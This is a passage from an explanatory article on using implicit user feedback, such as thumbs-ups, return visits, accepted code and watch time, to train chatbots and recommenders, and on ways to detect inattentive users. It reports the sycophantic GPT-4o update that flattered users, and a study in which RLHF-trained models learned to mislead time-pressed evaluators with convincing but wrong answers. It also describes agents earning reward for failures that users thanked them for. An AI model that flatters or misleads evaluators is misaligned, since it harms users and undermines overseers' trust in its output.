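The researchers simulated missing reactions in existing datasets with known ratings. As they describe it, a simulated user never copied an answer she disliked, and they hid the reactions to some liked answers at random. They could then compare each reward model with the original ratings using R², the share of the variation in those ratings that the model explained.

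| Dataset | R² when silence counts as dislike | R² with ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM had a higher R² than every other method tested. A chatbot trained with its reward model to refuse harmful requests scored 0.93 for safety on one benchmark, compared with 0.84 when the reward model counted silence as dislike.

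This is strong evidence against counting silence as dislike. It is less informative about inattentive people, because reactions were hidden at random, and more data can average out that kind of error. The method is motivated by users being less likely to copy good conversation than good code, but the simulated users showed no such difference. They also never copied anything by mistake, an error that Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

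### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

Thumbs-up data caused problems at OpenAI before Meta published its warning. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

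OpenAI said the thumbs data is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can fail.

ChatGPT's training used another user signal besides the thumbs ratings. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between two answers, a comparison that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained this way did well with users but improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

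Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT on some of its users. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and those who had it were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH flattered users too much and tried too hard to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI released it anyway. Staff later concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

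According to these accounts, user approval contributed to the shift, but they don't establish how much. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It has not published a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs data. The version it restored also had the problem, since Altman, the chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic.

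People can read praise of their business idea closely, enjoy it and press thumbs-up, so inattention is not the most obvious explanation. It could make the effect worse if users read only an opening compliment, but no one has tested this on the April update.

### Return visits to a chatbot

Return visits come later than a thumbs-up, so a flattering sentence in a reply should affect them less. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. It said it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

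The HH version fits that view poorly, since people returned to it more than to any other candidate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate of return had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. In October, after a less flattering model had become the default, the head of ChatGPT announced a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

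Many people return to a chatbot because it helps them, but a mistake can also bring a user back. If ChatGPT gives a user the wrong spreadsheet formula and she doesn't check it, she may return the next day to find out why the totals are wrong. A daily count of users then records her as active on two days, when a correct formula would have required only one visit.

Others come back because they have become attached. A joint study by OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for a month and found, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more, but it is a good reason not to treat daily visits as proof of benefit.

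Users can stay attached to a model for a long time. Fortune (2026) reported that users were protesting against OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, partly because they found the newer model cold. OpenAI said 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o every day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. These users chose the model deliberately, unlike people who keep a subscription because they have forgotten about it, but their loyalty doesn't show whether the model was good for them.

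Agents also weaken the link between visits and value. OpenAI noted in its August post that an agent can book an appointment or summarise an inbox without the user being in the app. The better the agent does this, the less often the user needs to open ChatGPT. By July 2026, OpenAI was advising business customers, in *A scorecard for the AI age*, to look beyond active users and renewed licences to the work that AI completes. Completed work is a better target, provided someone checks that it is correct.

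### Accepted code as a reward

The signal from coding assistants seems closer to finished work, because programmers keep the suggestions they want. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it trains its autocomplete model on what programmers accept. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day, which gave the company plenty of fresh feedback.

The company gave an example of a reward that discourages the model from interrupting people with bad guesses. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, its expected reward is

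0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only if programmers would accept it more than a quarter of the time. Below that rate, showing nothing earns more. Cursor reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, which is an improvement for a programmer who reads what she accepts.

Careless acceptance can push bad suggestions above the threshold. Suppose 60% of programmers read a suggestion and the other 40% accept it 90% of the time without reading. A suggestion that every attentive programmer would reject still has an acceptance rate of 36%. Its expected reward is 0.11, so the model learns to show it.

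Autocomplete usually offers short pieces of code, which people can check at a glance, so the real share of careless acceptances may be much lower. Longer suggestions take more effort to read, and if people skim them more often, the error will grow with length and the model will learn to overestimate how safe long suggestions are.

A developer training a coding model could reward only suggestions that are still in the file a week later. This would exclude code that the programmer accepted in haste and then deleted. But code stays in a file until somebody removes it, so this measure treats inaction as approval, and a faulty function that nobody has opened or run would be rewarded just like a correct one.

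When a coding agent works unattended, the programmer may never explicitly accept its changes. For example, the agent might change 30 files while she is in a meeting, run tests that pass and write a confident summary. She reads only the summary and replies "thanks". If the model's developer trains on that reply, the reward covers the changes to all 30 files, though she has looked at none of them.

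### Evaluators who are rushed or can't see the result

A model trained on such approval might learn to give answers that only look right. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to stand in for human approval. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct.

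Training made the outputs more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and by 18 on the programming task. The trained models learned, for example, to write programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

The evaluators were trying to get the answers right, so the study was more about limited time than indifference. Someone who spends 15 seconds on an answer is even less likely to find a hidden mistake. The experiment also used models from 2024, and its exact percentages may not apply to today's systems or to people helped by automated checks.

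Later work has moved from a single round of training to systems that keep learning from their users. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, gave small language models 30 tasks a day and trained them each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. He ran 127 of these "lives" with simulated users, each lasting from two weeks to a year.

In one set of experiments, the model shopped in a simulated online store and initially scored 13 out of 100. When the judge knew whether each purchase matched the request, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed near that level.

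Kongsilp then replaced this judge with a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. Some simulated shoppers were polite even when the assistant failed. One asked for loafers, got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly and left, and the judge gave this reaction the top score of 100. Three of the five models trained with that judge collapsed after the first night and mostly stopped buying anything. Each had learned from one to three of these polite reactions to failure.

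An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and ignored the reaction if not. Four of five models then scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, because so few reactions passed the check that the models had little to learn from. The strict check did keep out most of the false approval.

The setup of the last experiment is the closest to an agent working unattended. The model worked in customer service, where it could change a customer's booking or order in a database that the customer couldn't see. The improved judge interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. Interpreting the reactions more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the customers didn't know what had happened.

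Simulated customers can be more polite or more gullible than real ones, and the models were far smaller than those in commercial chatbots. The customer-service training was also difficult for other reasons, since even using a judge with access to the true results lowered the overall score. Still, the source of the false approvals is realistic, because a person who has not opened the changed files knows no more than the simulated customer.

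### A/B tests that share the training error

Companies usually check a new model with an A/B test. Random assignment makes it likely that any large difference between the two groups comes from the model, but it can't establish that a thumbs-up or a return visit means the same thing in both groups.

Suppose 60% of users read an answer and the rest react without reading. Readers approve 70% of the old model's answers, and non-readers approve 30%. The new model is worse, so readers approve only 65% of its answers. But it opens with more praise, so non-readers approve 50%.

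old model: 0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 30% = 54%

new model: 0.60 × 65% + 0.40 × 50% = 59%

The new model wins by five points, although the people who read its answers like them less. A larger test would only make the company more certain of the five-point lead. If the company had also trained the model on thumbs-ups, the test would mostly confirm that training had raised the thumbs-up rate.

An A/B test can still catch errors that its own measure doesn't share. Version 12 of Meta's chatbot scored well on a reward model but didn't please users, and the test revealed this because it measured what people did. If the new version had raised engagement by breaking off its stories halfway, the same test would have counted that as a success.

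OpenAI's tests in April 2025 had this weakness. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between answers and patterns of use, and those ratings were also part of the reward used to train the update. Flattery can raise all of these measures. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company set aside the concerns of expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off. It has since said it will block a release on such judgements even when A/B results look good.

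Simulating users doesn't remove the problem if the simulator learns from the same logs. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator on likes, shares, comments and other reactions from a short-video platform, then uses its predictions to reward a model that recommends products and films. The simulator can compare several recommendations for the same person without showing her any of them. But if a user left no like because she had stopped watching, an accurate simulator will predict no like, and the recommender will learn to avoid that item.

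The check has to use a record that the user's inattention can't alter. Kongsilp could count the failures in the customer-service experiment because the benchmark compared the database's final state with the correct one. The same attempts would have looked like successes if they had been judged only by the customers' thanks.

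## Detecting inattention with prompts, timers and sensors

Kongsilp could check his customers' thanks against a database, but a streaming service's playback log doesn't record whether anyone was watching. To find out, the service can ask viewers, let them say when they are going to sleep, or use sensors in the television, the earphones or the room.

### Asking whether anyone is there

On televisions and streaming devices, Netflix asks "Are you still watching?" after three episodes and 90 minutes of uninterrupted viewing. On other devices, the question appears after three episodes in a row if the viewer hasn't used the player's controls. YouTube uses only viewing time. For people with autoplay on, Google gives limits of 30 minutes of uninterrupted viewing on a phone, 60 on the web and 180 on a television.

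Netflix says the prompt stops people from losing their place in a series and wasting internet data. Google also mentions data and adds that the prompt protects the viewer's watch history, which YouTube uses for recommendations. So Google accepts that unattended videos can make a history less accurate. Neither company's help page mentions removing the minutes that played before an unanswered prompt.

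These rules limit how many minutes a sleeper can add, but Netflix's limit depends on episode length. The figures below assume the question appears only between episodes.

| Episode length | Question on a television | Question on other devices |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | After 100 minutes | After 60 minutes |
| 45 minutes | After 135 minutes | After 135 minutes |
| 60 minutes | After 180 minutes | After 180 minutes |

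A viewer who dozes off in front of the television after ten minutes therefore adds 90 unattended minutes to a sitcom's watch time and 170 to that of a drama with hour-long episodes. The prompt reduces the error, but the error is still larger for some programmes than for others.

A "yes" to the prompt shows that somebody was there to press the button, but not that she watched the previous three episodes, because she may have woken up when the sound stopped. If nobody answers, the viewer may have fallen asleep at any point since she last touched the controls, or she may have been awake and decided to go to bed.

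Software can also click the confirmation box for the viewer. The browser extension *YouTube NonStop* does this automatically on YouTube and has 700,000 users, according to its Chrome Web Store listing. Many of them probably leave videos or music playing while they do something else, so the extension confirms their presence when they are least likely to be watching.

Mike Fisher of GroupM, the advertising buyer, thought four hours was too long for platforms to wait before asking viewers if they were still watching, according to ARF's *If an Ad Plays When the TV is Off*. But he accepted that asking too often can annoy people who are watching short episodes. Engadget's *How to stop Netflix from asking 'are you still watching?'* recommends turning autoplay off. This removes the question and makes the log more accurate, because each new episode then requires a button press.

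A service could learn more from fewer interruptions by choosing sessions to interrupt at random. Suppose it interrupts 1,000 random sessions at 1 am and 300 people confirm that they are watching. This suggests that about 30% of sessions at that hour have an attentive viewer, give or take three percentage points, and the service can apply this figure to millions of sessions it never interrupts. It would need separate figures for different kinds of programme, because people fall asleep more often during some than others. The figure would also be slightly too low, since some people who were awake would use the interruption to stop watching.

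### The Netflix autoplay experiment

It is unclear how much these prompts change viewing, because the closest controlled experiment tested autoplay instead. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) recruited 76 American Netflix users who watched at least three times a week and had never turned autoplay off. They randomly chose half to turn it off and used a browser extension to check that it stayed off. After 10 to 17 days, participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, who compared this period with the previous six months.

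People without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day than the comparison group, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. Before the study, participants had averaged about 50 minutes a day and 56 minutes a session. The gap between episodes grew by 24 seconds, while the time between sessions showed no clear change.

Both groups watched more during the study than before it, probably because taking part made them think about Netflix, but the increase was 21 minutes smaller in the group without autoplay. That estimate is rough because a few heavy viewers can shift the average of 38 people. To judge how much viewing varied by chance, the researchers compared the study period with 164 slices of the previous six months. The slices started one day apart, so they overlapped heavily and covered only about 16 separate periods.

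Schaffner and colleagues see the result as evidence that autoplay keeps people watching, but acknowledge that Netflix's records can't show whether a viewer had left the room or fallen asleep. In open-ended comments, six participants mentioned relaxing or falling asleep to Netflix, and one mentioned playing *Pup Academy* for a dog. So for some of the 21 minutes, nobody may have been watching. Sending random prompts to both groups would help settle this. If people with autoplay answered less often, more of their extra viewing was probably unattended.

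After the study, about half of the participants who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to leave it off. One wanted it back to avoid getting out of bed to find the remote. Turning autoplay off for everyone would give a service better data, but it would also remove a feature many people like.

### Timers and excluded playlists

A listener who sets a 30-minute sleep timer in a music app tells the service in advance that she expects to fall asleep, and the timer limits how long the music plays unattended. She gives up little privacy, since she chose to set it. But she has to guess how long she needs, and the music may stop while she is still awake. If she uses the timer in her phone's clock app instead, the music service may record only an ordinary pause. A phone's sleep mode gives a similar signal if its owner lets the music app read it.

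Spotify lets people make this kind of declaration afterwards. In February 2023, it added a button that excludes a playlist from a listener's taste profile, the company's term for its interpretation of what she likes. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) traces the idea to an employee who worked on recommendations, whose listening was more than 30% sleep music and who was getting too much sleepy piano music.

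The button removes past and future plays of the playlist from the systems behind most of Spotify's recommendations. Spotify included past plays because someone who had played white noise every night for a year might otherwise wait many months to notice a difference. Plays of the same tracks from outside the playlist still count. Recently Played still shows everything, because it is meant to help people find what they have already played.

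The option now also covers single tracks, according to Spotify's *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile*. It isn't clear how complete the exclusion is, because Spotify says on the same page that excluded listens will have "less impact" on recommendations and that excluded sleep music won't affect playlists like Discover Weekly.

Spotify tested the button on visitors to about 100 playlists, such as Deep Sleep and Sing Along, and found that people who used it went on to play more recommended music. By October 2023, more than 20 million people had used it. On average they were playing about 4% more recommended music than before, and Spotify also reported nearly 10% more listening overall. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because people who correct their recommendations may already have been getting more interested in them. The increase in overall listening could also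 include extra sleep music played while people were asleep.

### Screens that report they are off

Advertisers have a strong reason to detect dead screens, and a streaming service could use the same tools for its programmes. IAB Tech Lab's *Open Measurement Enters CTV* (2022) describes software that app makers can add to measure whether an advertisement was visible. It provides two signals that bear on inattention:

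- Display connection status uses information from the device's audio port to work out whether an HDMI screen is active. If it finds none, it reports that 0% of the advertisement was in view.
- Last activity is the time of the latest event suggesting that someone was still watching, which the app has to supply. If a viewer last pressed a button at 9:10 pm, an advertisement at 11:40 pm comes with a gap of two and a half hours.

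The screen signal depends on the equipment. Fisher reported that older HDMI cables and soundbars can interrupt it, and his colleague Adam Gerber said there were tens of thousands of combinations of televisions, devices and apps, according to Beet.TV's *GroupM’s Gerber Is Turned Off By CTV’s ‘Continuous Play’ Problem* (2022). Even a correct reading can mislead, because someone who turns off the screen to listen to a concert through the soundbar may be listening closely.

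The 2022 version worked on Apple TV, Amazon Fire and Android TV, but not on Roku devices or on Samsung's and LG's own systems. The trade publication afaqs! later reported that support for Samsung and LG had brought coverage to 40% of the market. But in August 2026 the 4As, an American association of advertising agencies, said that adoption on connected televisions had lagged, partly because sellers reported that buyers weren't asking for it.

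IAB Europe (2026) opened a draft standard for public comment on 30 April 2026. The draft, *Connected TV (CTV) Measurement Framework and Transparency Principles*, would have companies not count advertisements delivered to a television that was off, and disclose whether a set was on or in standby. A service that applied the first rule to programmes would also exclude episodes that streaming sticks play while the television is off.

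The screen-recognition software behind GroupM and iSpot's figures reveals much more about a household than whether a set is on. Evans (2026) warns in *Your smart TV has one big problem* that television makers track what people watch second by second and make money from the data.

### Earphones that detect sleep

Earphones can help detect inattention where there is no screen. Apple's *Change settings for AirPods or AirPods Pro* lists five current and recent models that can pause audio when the wearer falls asleep, including the AirPods 5 and AirPods Pro 3. AirPods can also stop playing when someone takes them out. Apple's *Pause audio when you fall asleep with Powerbeats Pro 2* also covers sound from an Apple TV, so sleep detection can stop a film heard through earphones.

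The AirPods sleep setting is off by default, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 gave AirPods Pro a new setting*. heise's *Useful feature* reports that the earphones use their acceleration sensor to detect whether the wearer is moving. If they rely mainly on movement, they could mistake someone lying still with an audiobook for a sleeper and fail to detect a restless sleeper. Apple's instructions give no error rates.

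BGR's *Your AirPods Can Tell When You Fall Asleep* recommends the setting to people who fall asleep to white noise and wake up with flat batteries. The advice is good for people who only need the noise to fall asleep, but bad for those who need it all night to cover traffic or a snoring partner.

Apple's instructions explain how to turn the feature on, but not what happens to the sensor data or whether a music app can find out why playback stopped. The pause removes the unattended minutes, but if the app receives only a pause, the sleeper's 20-minute session looks the same as one from a listener who got bored, so the service can't tell that the recording worked. Someone who falls asleep just as quickly but plays the same recording through a speaker could log eight hours.

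### Sensors that watch the room

Cameras like those in the TVision study come closest to measuring attention. Advertisers are now trying to standardise such measures. IAB and MRC's *Attention Measurement Guidelines* (2025) describe attention as an increasingly important measure of how well advertising works. IAB Europe's draft requires attention measurement to confirm that the device was on and that a real person received the advertisement, but doesn't require identifying that person.

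A service could pay a few thousand households to accept a camera, as TVision did, and use the cameras to estimate how often people attend to different programmes at different hours. It could then use those averages to correct the watch time of other households, which would not need cameras. This limits the loss of privacy to people who agreed to it, although they may not watch television the way others do.

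Television makers may put presence detection in ordinary homes. Kommersant's *Samsung может представить телевизор с автопаузой при уходе зрителя* (2026), citing Korea JoongAng Daily, reported in November that Samsung was preparing a television that pauses when the viewer leaves. According to The Korea Daily's *Samsung AI TV* (2026), the company is expected to show a set with automated viewing controls at the CES 2027 technology trade show. Jaroszewski's *Oglądasz telewizję?*, on the Polish site Telepolis, says Samsung would use the monitoring partly for profiling and personalised advertising. This is a journalist's account, and Samsung may describe the feature differently when it goes on sale.

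Some Samsung televisions already have a motion sensor that turns the set on when someone walks into the room, and Hill (2026), in *I love my Samsung TV, but this feature was driving me crazy*, explains how to disable it. If the person has only come in to fetch a book, the television can end up playing with nobody watching. A television that paused when the room emptied would instead interrupt someone following the news from the kitchen.

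### Rain at night, jazz by day

After detecting that someone is asleep, a service still has to decide what to do with the session. Suppose a listener plays an hour of jazz each day while she cooks and eight hours of rain sounds each night, and falls asleep 20 minutes into the rain. In a week she plays 7 hours of jazz and 56 hours of rain sounds.

| What the service does with the nights | Rain counted in a week | Rain's share of her listening |
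|---|---|---|
| Counts every minute | 56 hours | 89% |
| Counts each minute as a tenth of a minute | 5.6 hours | 44% |
| Counts only the 20 minutes before she falls asleep | 2.3 hours | 25% |
| Discards them | 0 hours | 0% |

The service will recommend rain sounds while she is cooking if it counts every minute, and jazz at bedtime if it discards the night-time listening, even though she has chosen rain every night for a week. Giving the night-time listening less weight, as Hu and colleagues did for programmes on an unchanged channel, can produce recommendations that suit neither occasion.

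To see why, suppose a simple recommender describes each track by how much it resembles rain and how much it resembles jazz. A rain recording is (1, 0), a jazz track is (0, 1), and slow piano over rain is (0.7, 0.7). It multiplies these numbers by the two shares of her listening and adds the results. With the nights at a tenth of their weight, her shares are 0.44 and 0.56, so the scores are

rain recording: 1 × 0.44 + 0 × 0.56 = 0.44

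jazz track: 0 × 0.44 + 1 × 0.56 = 0.56

piano over rain: 0.7 × 0.44 + 0.7 × 0.56 = 0.70

The recommender will offer her piano over rain at any hour, though she has never chosen it. Counting only the 20 minutes before sleep would rank jazz first, with a score of 0.75, but it would do so at bedtime too.

The service can avoid this by keeping one profile for sleep and another for the rest of the day, and measuring success differently for each. It could judge jazz by skips, saved tracks and repeat plays, and rain by whether she leaves the recording alone once it starts and chooses it again on later nights.

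Minutes would be a poor measure for the rain recordings. Suppose one lasts eight hours and another 45 minutes, and she chooses them equally often and falls asleep equally well to both. The long one gets more than ten times as many minutes, but both score the same on the sleep measure. If the silence after 45 minutes wakes her up, she will probably stop choosing the short one, and the long one will correctly score higher on the sleep measure.

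The service still has to work out which purpose a session serves. A sleep timer is better evidence than the time of day, because a rule that everything after 11 pm is for sleep would misclassify a nurse who plays jazz at home after a late shift. Each profile also needs enough data. If a listener has played rain sounds only twice, giving those sessions less weight may work better than creating a separate profile.

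Spotify's exclusion button does part of this. If she excludes her rain playlist, Discover Weekly can recommend mostly jazz, and the rain playlist will still be easy to find in Recently Played. But the excluded plays no longer help Spotify find her a better rain recording.

### Who is left after filtering

Keeping only the sessions in which someone was paying attention also changes whose opinions the system learns from. Suppose an album has 50 daytime listeners, of whom 80% like it, and 50 late-night listeners, of whom 40% like it. Overall, 60% like it. If the service can confirm attention in 90% of the daytime sessions but only 20% of the late-night ones, it keeps 45 daytime listeners and 10 late-night ones. Its estimate then rises to 73%:

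(45 × 80% + 10 × 40%) / 55 = 73%

The service can correct this by dividing each session's weight by its chance of being kept. Each late-night session then counts as 5 and each daytime session as about 1.1, which brings the estimate back to 60%. But half of the estimate now depends on ten people. The correction also assumes that the late-night listeners who stayed attentive have the same tastes as those who didn't, and it can't represent people whose attention the service never confirms, such as those who refuse a camera and ignore every prompt.

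The people a filter removes may already be getting poor recommendations. Spotify found that people who played music for purposes like sleep used its recommendations less than other listeners. It didn't establish why, but if the recommendations suited them badly, training on even less of their listening could make those recommendations worse.

Reweighting can't correct the bias from filtering out inattentive sessions when a recording is meant to end the listener's attention. Suppose a rain recording puts 80% of its listeners to sleep within ten minutes. A service that keeps only sessions where the listener is still awake after ten minutes will have data only from the 20% for whom the recording hasn't worked yet.

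## Signals that come closer to what people value

A service can't tell from playback logs whether a rain recording worked for the people it put to sleep, because once asleep they do nothing the service could record. It can instead ask people for their opinion, look for actions that take some thought, or check later whether they got what they wanted. It helps to compare these signals by whether someone has to pay attention to produce them, what kind of value they capture, and how bias or manipulation can distort them.

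### Surveys in the feed

In January 2026, Meta described how it uses survey answers to rank Reels, the short videos on Facebook. Every day it picks some viewing sessions at random and asks viewers how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Meta converts the answers to yes or no.

This produces thousands of answers a day, which is very few for a service that has to score every video it might show. Meta therefore adds a small layer to its main ranking model, which already predicts how each viewer will behave towards each video. The layer takes those predictions, along with information about the viewer and the video, and learns which combinations go with a yes. It has few parameters, so a modest number of answers is enough to train it. It can then score videos that nobody has answered a question about.

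Suppose the layer used only two predictions and had learned this rule for the logarithm of the odds of a yes:

log-odds = −1 + 0.01 × predicted seconds watched + 20 × predicted chance of a like

If a video has a predicted watch time of 40 seconds and a 1% chance of a like, the layer predicts a 40% chance of a yes. For a video with a predicted 20 seconds and a 6% chance of a like, it predicts 60%. The layer therefore ranks the second video higher, although watch time alone would put the first one ahead. If unattended play inflates the predicted watch times, they will match the answers less closely, and training will give them less weight.

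Meta compared the layer with its older rules for inferring interests from behaviour. Precision is the share of a method's predicted matches that viewers confirmed, and recall is the share of all matching videos that the method found. The precision, recall and accuracy figures together imply that viewers said yes to about 39% of the videos, and the counts below use that share.

| Out of 1,000 rated videos | Older rules | Survey model |
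|---|---|---|
| Predicted to match | 369 | 411 |
| Predicted to match, and did | 178 | 260 |
| Matched, but missed | 215 | 133 |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The older rules were poor. Choosing videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, and always predicting "no" would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules.

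The layer's score is now one input to the ranking, which modestly boosts videos with a high score and demotes those with a low one. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention and more niche videos. Ratings should improve when a company trains on the same question it uses in the test, so the rating gains are less impressive than they look. The engagement figure at least shows that ratings improved without reducing activity.

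But a video can match a person's interests without doing them any good. A woman who worries about her health may truthfully answer that frightening videos about symptoms match her interests a great deal. The survey also gets no answers from people who are asleep. Meta weights the answers to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't, but everyone who responded was awake. The layer can therefore learn what a sleep narration is worth to viewers who are still awake, but its predictions for sleeping viewers are extrapolations.

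The same gap affects "valued watchtime", YouTube's count of time spent on highly rated videos, because it relies partly on predicted ratings. YouTube keeps some survey answers out of training to check the predictions, but that check covers only people who answered. Suppose viewers who are awake give a three-hour narration four stars, and the model also predicts four stars for a viewer who fell asleep after 15 minutes. All three hours then count as valued, including the time she was asleep.

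Satisfaction also has limits as a goal. YouTube gives the example of viewers who say they are very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat. For news and science, it therefore also has trained evaluators rate how authoritative a video is.

Kuaishou asks viewers whether they are satisfied with a video and lets them answer "uncertain". In ordinary training, the behavioural data would outweigh these rare answers, so Li and colleagues give the answers a small set of parameters that are adjusted for errors in predicting them, but not for errors in predicting behaviour. The main model can still use these parameters, and a further training term pushes it to rank satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones.

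In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent in both. The changes are in the right direction, but Kuaishou asks only people who have watched for seven seconds or half the video, which leaves out anyone who swiped away immediately. Those viewers were probably the least satisfied.

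### The wording of the question

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested which of three questions best predicts whether someone will return to a video feed. They collected between 59,000 and 76,000 answers to each question from users in 18 countries. The questions appeared at random, whether or not the person had skipped the video. The researchers then used four weeks of past behaviour, same-day activity and other information to model who would return the next day, both with and without the person's answer.

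| Question added to the model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Was the video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| How far does it match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. When the platform used predicted answers to that question in its ranking for two weeks, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by about 1.4% and clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%.

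People apparently forecast their own visits quite well, but that doesn't make the visits valuable to them. Someone who opens the app every morning out of habit can truthfully answer "very likely" about any video. The model allowed for past behaviour, so measured habit can't explain the whole gain, but a habit that had only just started could. The interest question barely helped here, although the Reels model built on it improved retention. These results are compatible because predicting which people will return is a different task from choosing better videos for them.

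Small changes in a survey question's wording can change the answers. Practitioners at the workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* said that people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get ratings below four on a five-point scale, because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

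Other surveys measure harm instead of enjoyment. *USM* (2024) describes a model that predicts which videos users would call inappropriate. After its launch, user reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Such a model could work well for offensive clips but not help with harmless videos that play when nobody is watching.

A viewer has to be awake enough to answer any of these surveys, although an answer doesn't prove that she read the question carefully. The surveys are fairly hard for outsiders to manipulate, because the company chooses whom to ask. A video maker can't have the survey sent to 10,000 fans, though she can ask viewers to give five stars if they receive it.

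### Asking the next day

Some platforms ask about the last session when the next one begins. This is a great improvement for sleep recordings, because by then the listener has woken up and knows how she slept. Asking later can also capture regret that an immediate rating would miss. For example, somebody might give a video five stars at 1 am and regret the lost hour at 8 am.

If users are asked the next day whether a session satisfied them, only those who come back can answer. Suppose half of users were satisfied with last night's session. If 80% of the satisfied users return the next day but only 40% of the others do, 67% of those who see the question will have been satisfied. A message sent to everyone would reach those who stayed away, but few of them would reply. It is also hard to tell from a rating of a whole session which videos the viewer valued, and after 60 short clips the viewer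 may remember only two.

A cheaper approach is to look for signs of regret in behaviour. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls tolerance, when someone starts a video out of curiosity, realises she doesn't want it and keeps watching for a while. In the paper's surveys, 94% of respondents said they had hesitated over a recommendation, and 59% felt frustrated or thought they had wasted their time after exploring something that turned out not to interest them. About 70% said they would eventually leave a platform where this kept happening. However, the respondents came mostly from a Chinese website for software developers, and people say they will leave platforms more often than they actually leave.

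The researchers then changed the labels on a Chinese video platform, where every click had counted as a success. Under the new labels, a click counted fully only if the person watched a larger share of the video than her own average. Clicks below that average counted as failures in two test groups and as weak successes in the other two, with less weight the further the viewing fell below the average. Each group had 80,000 users and was tested for a week.

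| Group | Clicks with below-average viewing | Next-day retention | Time on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| 2 | Failure | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| 3 | Weak success | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| 4 | Weak success | +0.58% | −1.77% |

Daily results vary widely, from −1.82% to +2.70% within group 3 alone, so no single group's results are convincing. The four groups together are better evidence, because retention was higher than in the comparison groups on 21 of the 28 days. In three of the four groups, people came back slightly more often but spent less time on the platform, so a company that judged the change by watch time would have rejected it.

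This method detects people who leave, so it misses people who have fallen asleep. It could also penalise videos that a person watched before falling asleep. Suppose a viewer watches half of each of 20 videos, then falls asleep while 20 more play to the end. Her average share watched is now 75%. The videos she attended to fall below that average and count as unwanted, while those she slept through count as full successes. Removing unattended plays before calculating each person's average would avoid this.

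### Acts that take a decision

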